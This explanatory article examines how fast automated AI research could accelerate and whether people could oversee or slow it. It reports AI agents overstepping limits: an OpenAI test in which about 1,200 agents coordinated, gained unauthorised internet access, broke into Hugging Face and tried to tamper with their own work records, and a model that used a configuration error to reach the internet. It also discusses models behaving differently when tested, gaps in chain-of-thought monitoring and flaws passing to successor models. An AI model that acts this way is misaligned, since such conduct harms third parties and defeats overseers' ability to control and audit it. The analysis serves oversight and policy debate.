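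## How fast could progress become, and where would it stop?

When returns to research effort exceed 1, progress in the growth equation accelerates until software quality reaches infinity on a definite date. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 19 months. By month 17, progress is ten times as fast and the next doubling takes 12 days.

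No AI company could follow that curve to the end. The equation assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately, but a new flagship model takes about three months to train. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, worked out that when improvements arrive after a delay, infinity becomes much harder to reach, though growth can still be extremely fast.

### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while super-exponential growth has one that keeps shrinking. Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth in which the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. The table shows three made-up quantities that all start at 1. The exponential one doubles once a year, and the super-exponential one doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on.

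| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2 billion | infinite |

The singular quantity is the smallest of the three for four years. A week before the end it is still only about 260, and it overtakes the super-exponential one in the last tenth of a second. So knowing whether a curve eventually reaches infinity doesn't help much in predicting how fast it grows before then.

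The growth equation makes dA/dt, the speed of progress, proportional to a power of A. If that power is above 1, growth is singular, so the equation cannot produce the super-exponential column. Ord shows that other equations can. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Then

dA/dt = constant × A × log A

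This kind of growth is faster than any exponential but, unlike singular growth, does not reach infinity in finite time. In equations without delays, it occurs in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth, and a slight change in how hard ideas are to find would move a process out of that range. In equations with delays, it is the usual form of super-exponential growth.

A forecaster could easily mistake one kind of growth for another. If a company's models improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, they would be about 310 times better after a year. Anyone who relied on the growth equation would conclude that the models' abilities would soon become infinite, but under this pattern they remain finite at every future date.

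### Why the length of each loop matters

Ord's argument depends on the generation time, which also made Fermi's reactor slow enough to control. If every generation of AI takes six months, only eight fit into four years. Each improves on the last by a finite amount, so the total improvement over those four years is also finite, however large. The same holds if generations get shorter but never take less than some fixed minimum, such as a week or a minute.

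To reach infinity by a fixed date, a process has to fit infinitely many generations into the time before it. Ord calls the time taken by generation n Tₙ and the improvement it brings ΔAₙ. His theorem states that growth is singular if, and only if, both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cross infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. Generations that take a year, six months, three months and so on satisfy it, because their total never exceeds two years. Generations that take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink toward zero, but they don't satisfy it, because their total grows without limit. After ten years, about 12,400 of them have gone by and each new one takes only 42 minutes.

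The condition on improvements is much easier to meet. Each improvement can add the same amount as the one before, or even less, as long as the total grows without limit.

Singular growth requires the curve's slope, which is the improvement divided by the time taken, to rise without limit before a fixed date. Larger improvements and shorter generations both make the curve steeper, but only shorter generations let infinitely many steps happen by that date. A shrinking doubling time is therefore weak evidence of singular growth. If successive six-month generations brought one, two, four and eight doublings, the doubling time would fall from six months to about three weeks, but growth would still never become infinite.

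Neither condition can make up for the other, and Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, generation n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, generation n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process reaches infinity in a finite time, even though its improvements are tiny.

The process that reaches infinity takes about 101 years to get there, and after 99 years A has risen by only about 400. The process that never reaches infinity, starting from A = 1, reaches a 620-digit number in 25 months. So the theorem is useful for judging whether an equation's prediction of infinity makes sense, but it is a bad guide to how worried to be. Ord says that AI research could become dangerously fast without singular growth. If it ran ten times as fast as human research and never accelerated again, it would still deliver a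 decade of progress every year.

### Solomonoff's infinity in four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model in which generation times shrink fast enough. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. Because the researchers run on these computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months:

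2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At the end of year four, both the speed of the computers and the amount of research are infinite.

In the original model, Solomonoff (1985, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*) assumed that computing costs halve every four years while people do the research, and that society then buys more and more artificial computer scientists. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community has, the model's progress becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the amount spent.

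Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, as his equations implied, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely. He also recognized that this growth depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies.

If no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run, the doublings in the simplified example take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. After four years, computers are 2⁵, or 32, times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold each year. A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, and would arrive after seven years and nine months with the three-month minimum, compared with just under four years without it.

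A minimum of this kind almost certainly exists, and it greatly affects the outcome. According to Ord, the loops that could improve AI range from building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, which takes decades, to changing the software around a model, which takes seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own surrounding software might improve for a while but would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model.

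### Faster, then steady, then flat

Ord finds it plausible that each generation would improve AI by a fixed percentage and that generation times would eventually stop shrinking. In that case, progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generations would get shorter and growth would be super-exponential. Once generation times stopped shrinking, growth would be exponential again, but far faster than before. Finally, progress would flatten out as AI approached some maximum level.

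If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress during the fast phase would be linear. How soon AI reached that phase would depend on more than the length of each generation. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI has to both take over more tasks and get more research out of the same chips, and the slower of the two determines the speed of progress.

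This sequence is a reasoned guess, not a forecast from data. If it is right, a slowdown after a period of acceleration would not mean that AI was near its maximum capability, because progress can stop accelerating long before AI stops improving.

### What could stop it

An explosion would end at the lowest ceiling in its path, and that ceiling could be far below the highest one. Ord lists several:

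- **Algorithms.** Even the best possible neural network, the type of program behind today's models, might be much less intelligent than the best possible program on the same computer.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Data.** Some skills depend on knowledge that people rarely put into words, so an otherwise very intelligent system might have no way to learn them.
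- **Physical resources.** The solar system has only one star to power computers, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

The process could also stall before reaching any of these ceilings, because of a weakness in the AI that started it or because the systems became too complicated to improve. Two explosions might therefore end at quite different levels. Anyone who assumes the result would be a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine needs a reason to think the process would not stop at a lower ceiling.

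Forethought has tried to quantify the room for improvement. It measures this in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Feedback loop | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about a trillionfold (10¹²) | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about a millionfold (10⁶) | about 65% |
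| Chip production | about 100,000-fold (10⁵) | about 80% |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% when chip production is included. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might slow progress. The estimated gain from chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and collecting all the sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

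The software figure combines two gains, the first much better supported than the second. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain. Human brains show that this is physically possible, provided the estimate for the brain is about right. The second gain is a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond the brain, and no comparable example shows that it is possible.

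A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings. Forethought says effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, so 40 doublings would take ten years at that pace. It puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times as fast, or one doubling a day, which would exhaust the possible software gains in 40 days. Progress might never get that fast, because it would have to accelerate for a long time first and might reach a limit before then.

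Forethought estimates that the software gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if the past relationship between effective compute and ability continued.

### When infinity means a perfect score

Whether progress in chess programs looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by 78% every year, which is exponential growth. Ord complains that papers have called progress in chess merely linear because they looked only at the ratings.

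Switching to a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot turn singular growth into ordinary growth, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Some other changes of scale can remove a singularity. Suppose an AI system gets 60% of its tasks right in one year, then 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% in the following years. Its accuracy rises steadily, but its average number of tasks per failure goes from 2.5 to 3.3, 5, 10 and then infinity. Ord compares this to a singularity that physicists once found in their description of the edge of a black hole, which turned out to result from their choice of coordinates.

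He warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean that a model always succeeds at the kinds of computer work METR tests, however long the task. The model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality. A sharp rise in the time horizon would be important evidence about performance on those tasks, but weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

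Most of the growth equations describe efficiency, which could grow explosively while some abilities stayed below human level. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at work that no program can score.

At the rate Cunningham and colleagues found for past models, the 370-fold gain in efficiency in the 17-month example adds about 38 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of ability. That is a little over twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. It would be a very large change in 17 months, but far smaller than "370 times" makes it sound.

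### A decade in a year

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that automated research would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, starts from a trend in which algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, or roughly 100,000 times as efficient over a decade. He then assumes that a leading company could run about 100 million automated researchers, up from a few hundred human ones.

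Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times as much research effort would make progress only ten times as fast, because the company would have no more compute for experiments. At that rate, each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by less than 50%. The tenfold speed-up is a judgment, though it sounds cautious. He finds it hard to believe that so many excellent researchers would fail to use the same chips at least ten times as well. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects could use three to ten times less compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.

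Whether this is cautious depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which ρ represents in the formula for combining labour and compute. With equal weights on the two, a tenfold speed-up takes about 4,000 times the labour if ρ is −0.25 and is impossible however much labour is added if ρ is −1.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the acceleration could sustain itself. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, which implies returns to research effort of 2. Using Ho and Whitfill's figures for staff growth at OpenAI would lower his estimate to about 1.4, and counting the growth in compute as well would lower it to about 1. But his forecast doesn't depend entirely on the acceleration sustaining itself. He thinks the sudden increase in researchers would produce a huge one-time gain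 even if the loop then weakened.

In his slower timetable, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times a year later, and 10 times or more by 2028 or 2029. The first stage fits the 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research fairly well. The later stages require AI to do more than 90% of the research and then all of it, so the evidence for the first stage is of little help in judging them.

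### A more cautious forecast

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a growth model many times with different inputs. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. The model's inputs are the initial speed-up when automated researchers start work, the returns to research effort (r), and the distance to the limits of software. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Forethought.

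That range covers almost every possible outcome. Suppose automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, and λ is 1. Software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months, so the next doubling takes about 17 days. The table shows what follows in the first year if chips stay the same and we ignore delays. It converts doublings into years of progress using Forethought's figure for all AI progress, one doubling every three months.

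| r | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.8 years |
| 1.0 | 21 | 5.3 years |
| 1.2 | no limit after about 5 months | depends on the ceiling |

With this initial speed-up, making three years of progress in one year requires an r of only about 0.88, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself. This helps explain how Davidson and Houlden can consider this more likely than not even though Forethought gives the software loop only an even chance of accelerating. At an r of 1.2, the equation goes to infinity in the time of two training runs, so the result depends on the ceiling and the minimum generation time.

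Davidson and Houlden also measure a year of progress differently from Aschenbrenner. They count all recent AI progress, including the part that came from more chips, while he counts only algorithms. His "decade" of progress, a 100,000-fold gain, is about 17 doublings, or a little over four years of overall progress at Forethought's pace. Ten years in their sense would take about 40 doublings, which is the limit on software gains in Forethought's central estimate.

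The chance of such an extreme explosion therefore depends heavily on the weakest input, the estimate of how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain. Davidson made this estimate by asking various people to guess and having others review the results. In the comments on the article, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also include lower ceilings, at which even a loop with a high r would stop early.

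## Could people oversee, slow or stop automated AI research?

Faster research would leave less time to check each new system. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does today, a three-month safety review would span two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the company might replace the system before the reviewers finished their report.

### What would arrive sooner

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring benefits forward by years or decades, including medical cures and possibly atom-by-atom manufacturing. But they also say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* adds that daily life could change far more slowly than the laboratories do, since companies would have to redesign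 their work and people would have to learn when to trust the systems.

These delays would slow some dangers less than they slow the benefits. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. AI that sped up the design of both equally would still help an attacker more. In purely digital fields such as cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though slow human organisations may hold defenders back. They also point out that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does in general, which would give society more time. That is only partly reassuring, because hacking is one of the dangers.

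Automated AI research could also weaken checks on power, which work only while no government or company can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. A government that had automated its own offices would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. However, Chan and colleagues argue that AI technology may spread quickly enough to preserve a balance, and that better defences could make conflict less likely. They cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If that lag stayed the same while research went ten times as fast, open models would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

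People could also lose control of the AI systems themselves. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues counter that AI could also speed up safety research. The benefit would depend on how much of the checking people could still do and how much they could safely leave to AI.

### More than anyone could read

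Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint from June, compares what 10,000 research agents would write with what 1,000 people could read:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

1,000 people × 250 words a minute × 40 hours a week ≈ 10⁸ words a day

If each token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the 1,000 people can read. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's stock of AI chips, which has been doubling every seven months. By September 2030, the agents would write about a million times as much as the same 1,000 people could read.

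The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a report on one model running on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Lermen also assumes that the chips are never idle and that the agents have enough computing power for their experiments. At that speed, each agent writes 86 million tokens a day, over 170 times the half-million that Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's working day. The gap between what the agents would write and what people could read is therefore very uncertain in size. But even if each agent wrote only half a million tokens a day, the 10,000 agents would produce five billion, nearly 60 times what the 1,000 people could read.

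The people in charge of automated research could check a sample of the work, since no head of a laboratory reads everything the staff write. If they read one page in 10,000, chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appeared on 30,000 pages, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that appeared on 100. Sampling would therefore usually catch common mistakes but would probably miss a rare act of sabotage.

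People also tend to stop checking automated work once the first few rounds look fine. Lermen cites research that found this pattern in other kinds of automation, and expects it to be worse in AI research, where a quick look reveals little about whether the work is sound.

### How a flaw could reach the next system

A flaw in an automated researcher's goals could spread to the systems it builds, whereas a mistake in an ordinary program stays in that program until someone fixes it.

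Suppose a model is slightly biased toward results that look successful over results that are successful. A company uses it to write training examples for the next model and to grade that model's attempts. The grading model gives high marks to convincing work, including some that is wrong. Training strengthens whatever earns high marks, so the new model learns the same bias. The company then uses the new model to train and grade its own successor. This can happen without anyone intending it. Chan and colleagues also warn that a system with the wrong goals might "poison" its successors' development.

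A limited version of this route already exists. Chen and colleagues had agents running on one Claude model train an early version of another. They also caught some agents cheating in other parts of the study, but a company running a million agents might not catch every one that cheats.

The effect of an inherited flaw would depend on whether it grew or faded with each generation of AI. If each generation kept four-fifths of the flaw's strength, about a tenth would remain after ten generations. If each made it a fifth stronger, it would be about six times as strong by then. Nobody knows which is more realistic, because no one has run even one generation of AI research without people. Fresh data and tests with known answers might remove a flaw. But developers can correct only the flaws they detect, so the flaws that lasted would tend to be those their tests missed.

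Today a company that finds a serious flaw in a new model can go back to an earlier one, retrain the new one or pause. Lermen worries most about a system capable enough to resist all three.

### Could AI do the checking?

AI can read as fast as AI writes, so AI monitors could help people oversee automated research. Lermen describes a proposal from Google DeepMind in which inexpensive monitors check the work and pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. People could then concentrate on a few difficult cases. Agents could also do safety research, as they already do on some narrow problems. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, having less calendar time would matter less.

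Lermen doubts that it would speed up as much, because honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to score than code or mathematics. Researchers also disagree about how to define some of these goals.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview, in about 1% of transcripts the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Measurements of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. When the company suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that test results can make a model look safer than it is.

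Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and some researchers are developing models that reason without words. An automated researcher might adopt such a method because it saves computing power, which would leave monitors with much less reasoning to read.

Lermen sees relying on AI overseers as circular, since trustworthy ones are among the things safety research is supposed to produce. The problem is only partly circular, because people can test a monitor by planting known faults, and the monitor may not need to be as capable as the system it watches. But today's monitoring has had serious gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide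 hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The best evidence of what a large group of agents can do without anyone planning it comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents. Each agent was meant to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents found a way to communicate, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

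Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known harm.

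The agents were taking hacking tests, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do in ordinary AI research. But they coordinated even though their developer had meant to keep them apart, so an overseer cannot assume that a thousand agents will act independently. They also tried to alter the records that people would need to find out what had happened.

Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a more capable group with similar goals could take over computers across the whole internet. His fear rests on a judgment about how quickly hacking ability will grow, which the July incident alone cannot confirm.

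### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, blocked their access to the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It later said that the pause had come at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

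On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

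These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks when it chooses to. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for as long as safety required, because OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume, and Anthropic will do the same.

Outsiders also have little way to verify that a company has paused. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post still argues that Anthropic did move the date, because its share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

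### A speed limit on the loop

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

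He called this goal "pacing the frontier" and linked to an open letter of that name. His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company with access similar to an employee's, setting common limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea of a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his evaluators, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

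In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI building its successors without people. To limit "the speed of the AI automation loop", a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. It could still use the model for safety work during the wait.

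A waiting period mainly lengthens the generation time, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor, so it can slow an acceleration but cannot reliably end one. The nuclear comparison is therefore slightly inexact, because a control rod lowers k and can shut a reaction down. A waiting period would still set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem keeps progress from becoming infinite in a finite time.

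The delay might be short, though. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, less than the year or two that Amodei wants, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research hardly slows because the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly less capable. These figures come from a single forecasting model, but the same reasoning would apply wherever one generation was only slightly better than the last.

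Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. The rule also lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety work. If a law covered only much more capable models, a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

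Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects to the scale of Amodei's plan because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

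This disagreement depends on how hard the safety problem is. If researchers need another year or two to solve it, a country with a modest lead could perhaps slow down alone without losing that lead. If they need ten years, only an international agreement would give them enough time.

### What governments could require

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because once it does, progress would outrun normal lawmaking. They propose that companies report on their automated research to governments and outside auditors. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses internally or do not specify what the company must disclose. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that outsiders might miss an acceleration because most people already cannot keep up with AI's current pace, just as a car at 300 miles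 an hour looks much like one at 200 to someone standing by the road.

Auditors could also work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Other proposals would limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or let authorities pause particular research in a data centre. Companies might have to run some automated research on networks cut off from the internet. Governments would also need ways to verify that companies and other countries kept to any agreement.

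Amodei's proposed law overlaps with much of this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and could stop a company from passing certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei does not give values for these thresholds, so it is hard to say how much the law would slow companies down.

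OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a separate proposal on the same day. They want society to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each successive threshold. They argue that even a system that tried to follow instructions could become too hard for people to understand and control.

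None of these November proposals had become law by early December. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

Competition is one obstacle to a slowdown, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. This is why OpenAI wants common standards and Amodei wants a law. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Amodei hopes a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's safety standards still far too low.

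A national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei would combine such a law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has endorsed a British proposal for a global pact requiring that people always control AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits but firms that make many small models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which addresses much of this objection, but the law would still raise costs for a smaller company trying to catch up.

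Governments could also misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow every company except one it favoured. That would concentrate power, one of the dangers the law is meant to prevent. An embedded auditor could verify that a company had paused, but could do little about a government that applied the rule unfairly.

Delay would also lead to deaths if it postponed medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, cures would come too late for some patients even with the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculate, and for far more with a slowdown of many years. People who favour the longer delay accept that harm because they think a mistake with superhuman AI could be permanent.

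## Why do researchers disagree, and which measurements would decide it?

The value of delay depends partly on how likely an intelligence explosion is, and researchers who have read the same public evidence give very different estimates. Most expect AI to take over more and more of AI research. They disagree mainly about how far this will go and what would follow.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

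*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five came from non-profits and other companies.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 must have held both views. The views are compatible because most of them worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, and a modest speed-up would be enough for that.

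The company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through small improvements. The university researchers more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual.

Company staff said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot. Interviewees also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations help account for the split but don't show which side is right. The split isn't absolute, since researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft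 wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who worry about automated research may be more willing to talk about it. If they were three times as likely as others to accept, 20 out of 25 participants would correspond to only about 57% of those invited.

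The counts are also rough. One author sorted the themes alone, and Claude classified the answers behind the charts. In the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results section, half of the 20 who answered clearly did. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common each view is.

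### What the forecasts are about

Some well-known forecasts are about when AI will be able to do AI research, and others are about how fast progress will then become. Jack Clark of Anthropic makes the first kind in his newsletter issue *Automating AI Research*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites another of this kind by Sam Altman of OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, covers both. In it, AI starts the year doing research tasks under human direction, then learns to improve itself faster than people can follow.

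In a pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to estimate the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast.

| Forecast | Made in | What it is about | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Automated research, then an explosion | During 2027 |
| METR's experts | August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
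| METR's superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | By 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |

Clark's 60% and the experts' 20% are compatible. Someone could accept both by thinking that, if AI became able to do all the research by then, the chance of progress tripling in speed that soon would be at most one in three. Even a tripling would compress three years of progress into one, which is well short of compressing years into months. Forecasts of general AI address a different question, because they depend on abilities that AI research may not need.

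### Do benchmark gains carry over to open-ended research?

Clark bases his forecast largely on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. In one of them, CORE-Bench, an agent must use the code from a research paper to reproduce its results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark does not think AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but he argues that it may not need to, because AI mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, find out what breaks and fix it.

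A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed argued that current models would struggle to produce an idea that changes the field, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. The agents whose NeurIPS papers reviewers rejected fit that view, since they started with sensible ideas but dropped them too soon.

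AI also still trails people on some research tasks that can be scored. In PostTrainBench, an agent tries to improve a small model through further training. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25% to 28% by April 2026, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. He expects such gaps to close quickly, as they did on CORE-Bench. He may be right about this test, but success on it would not settle whether AI can choose what to work on.

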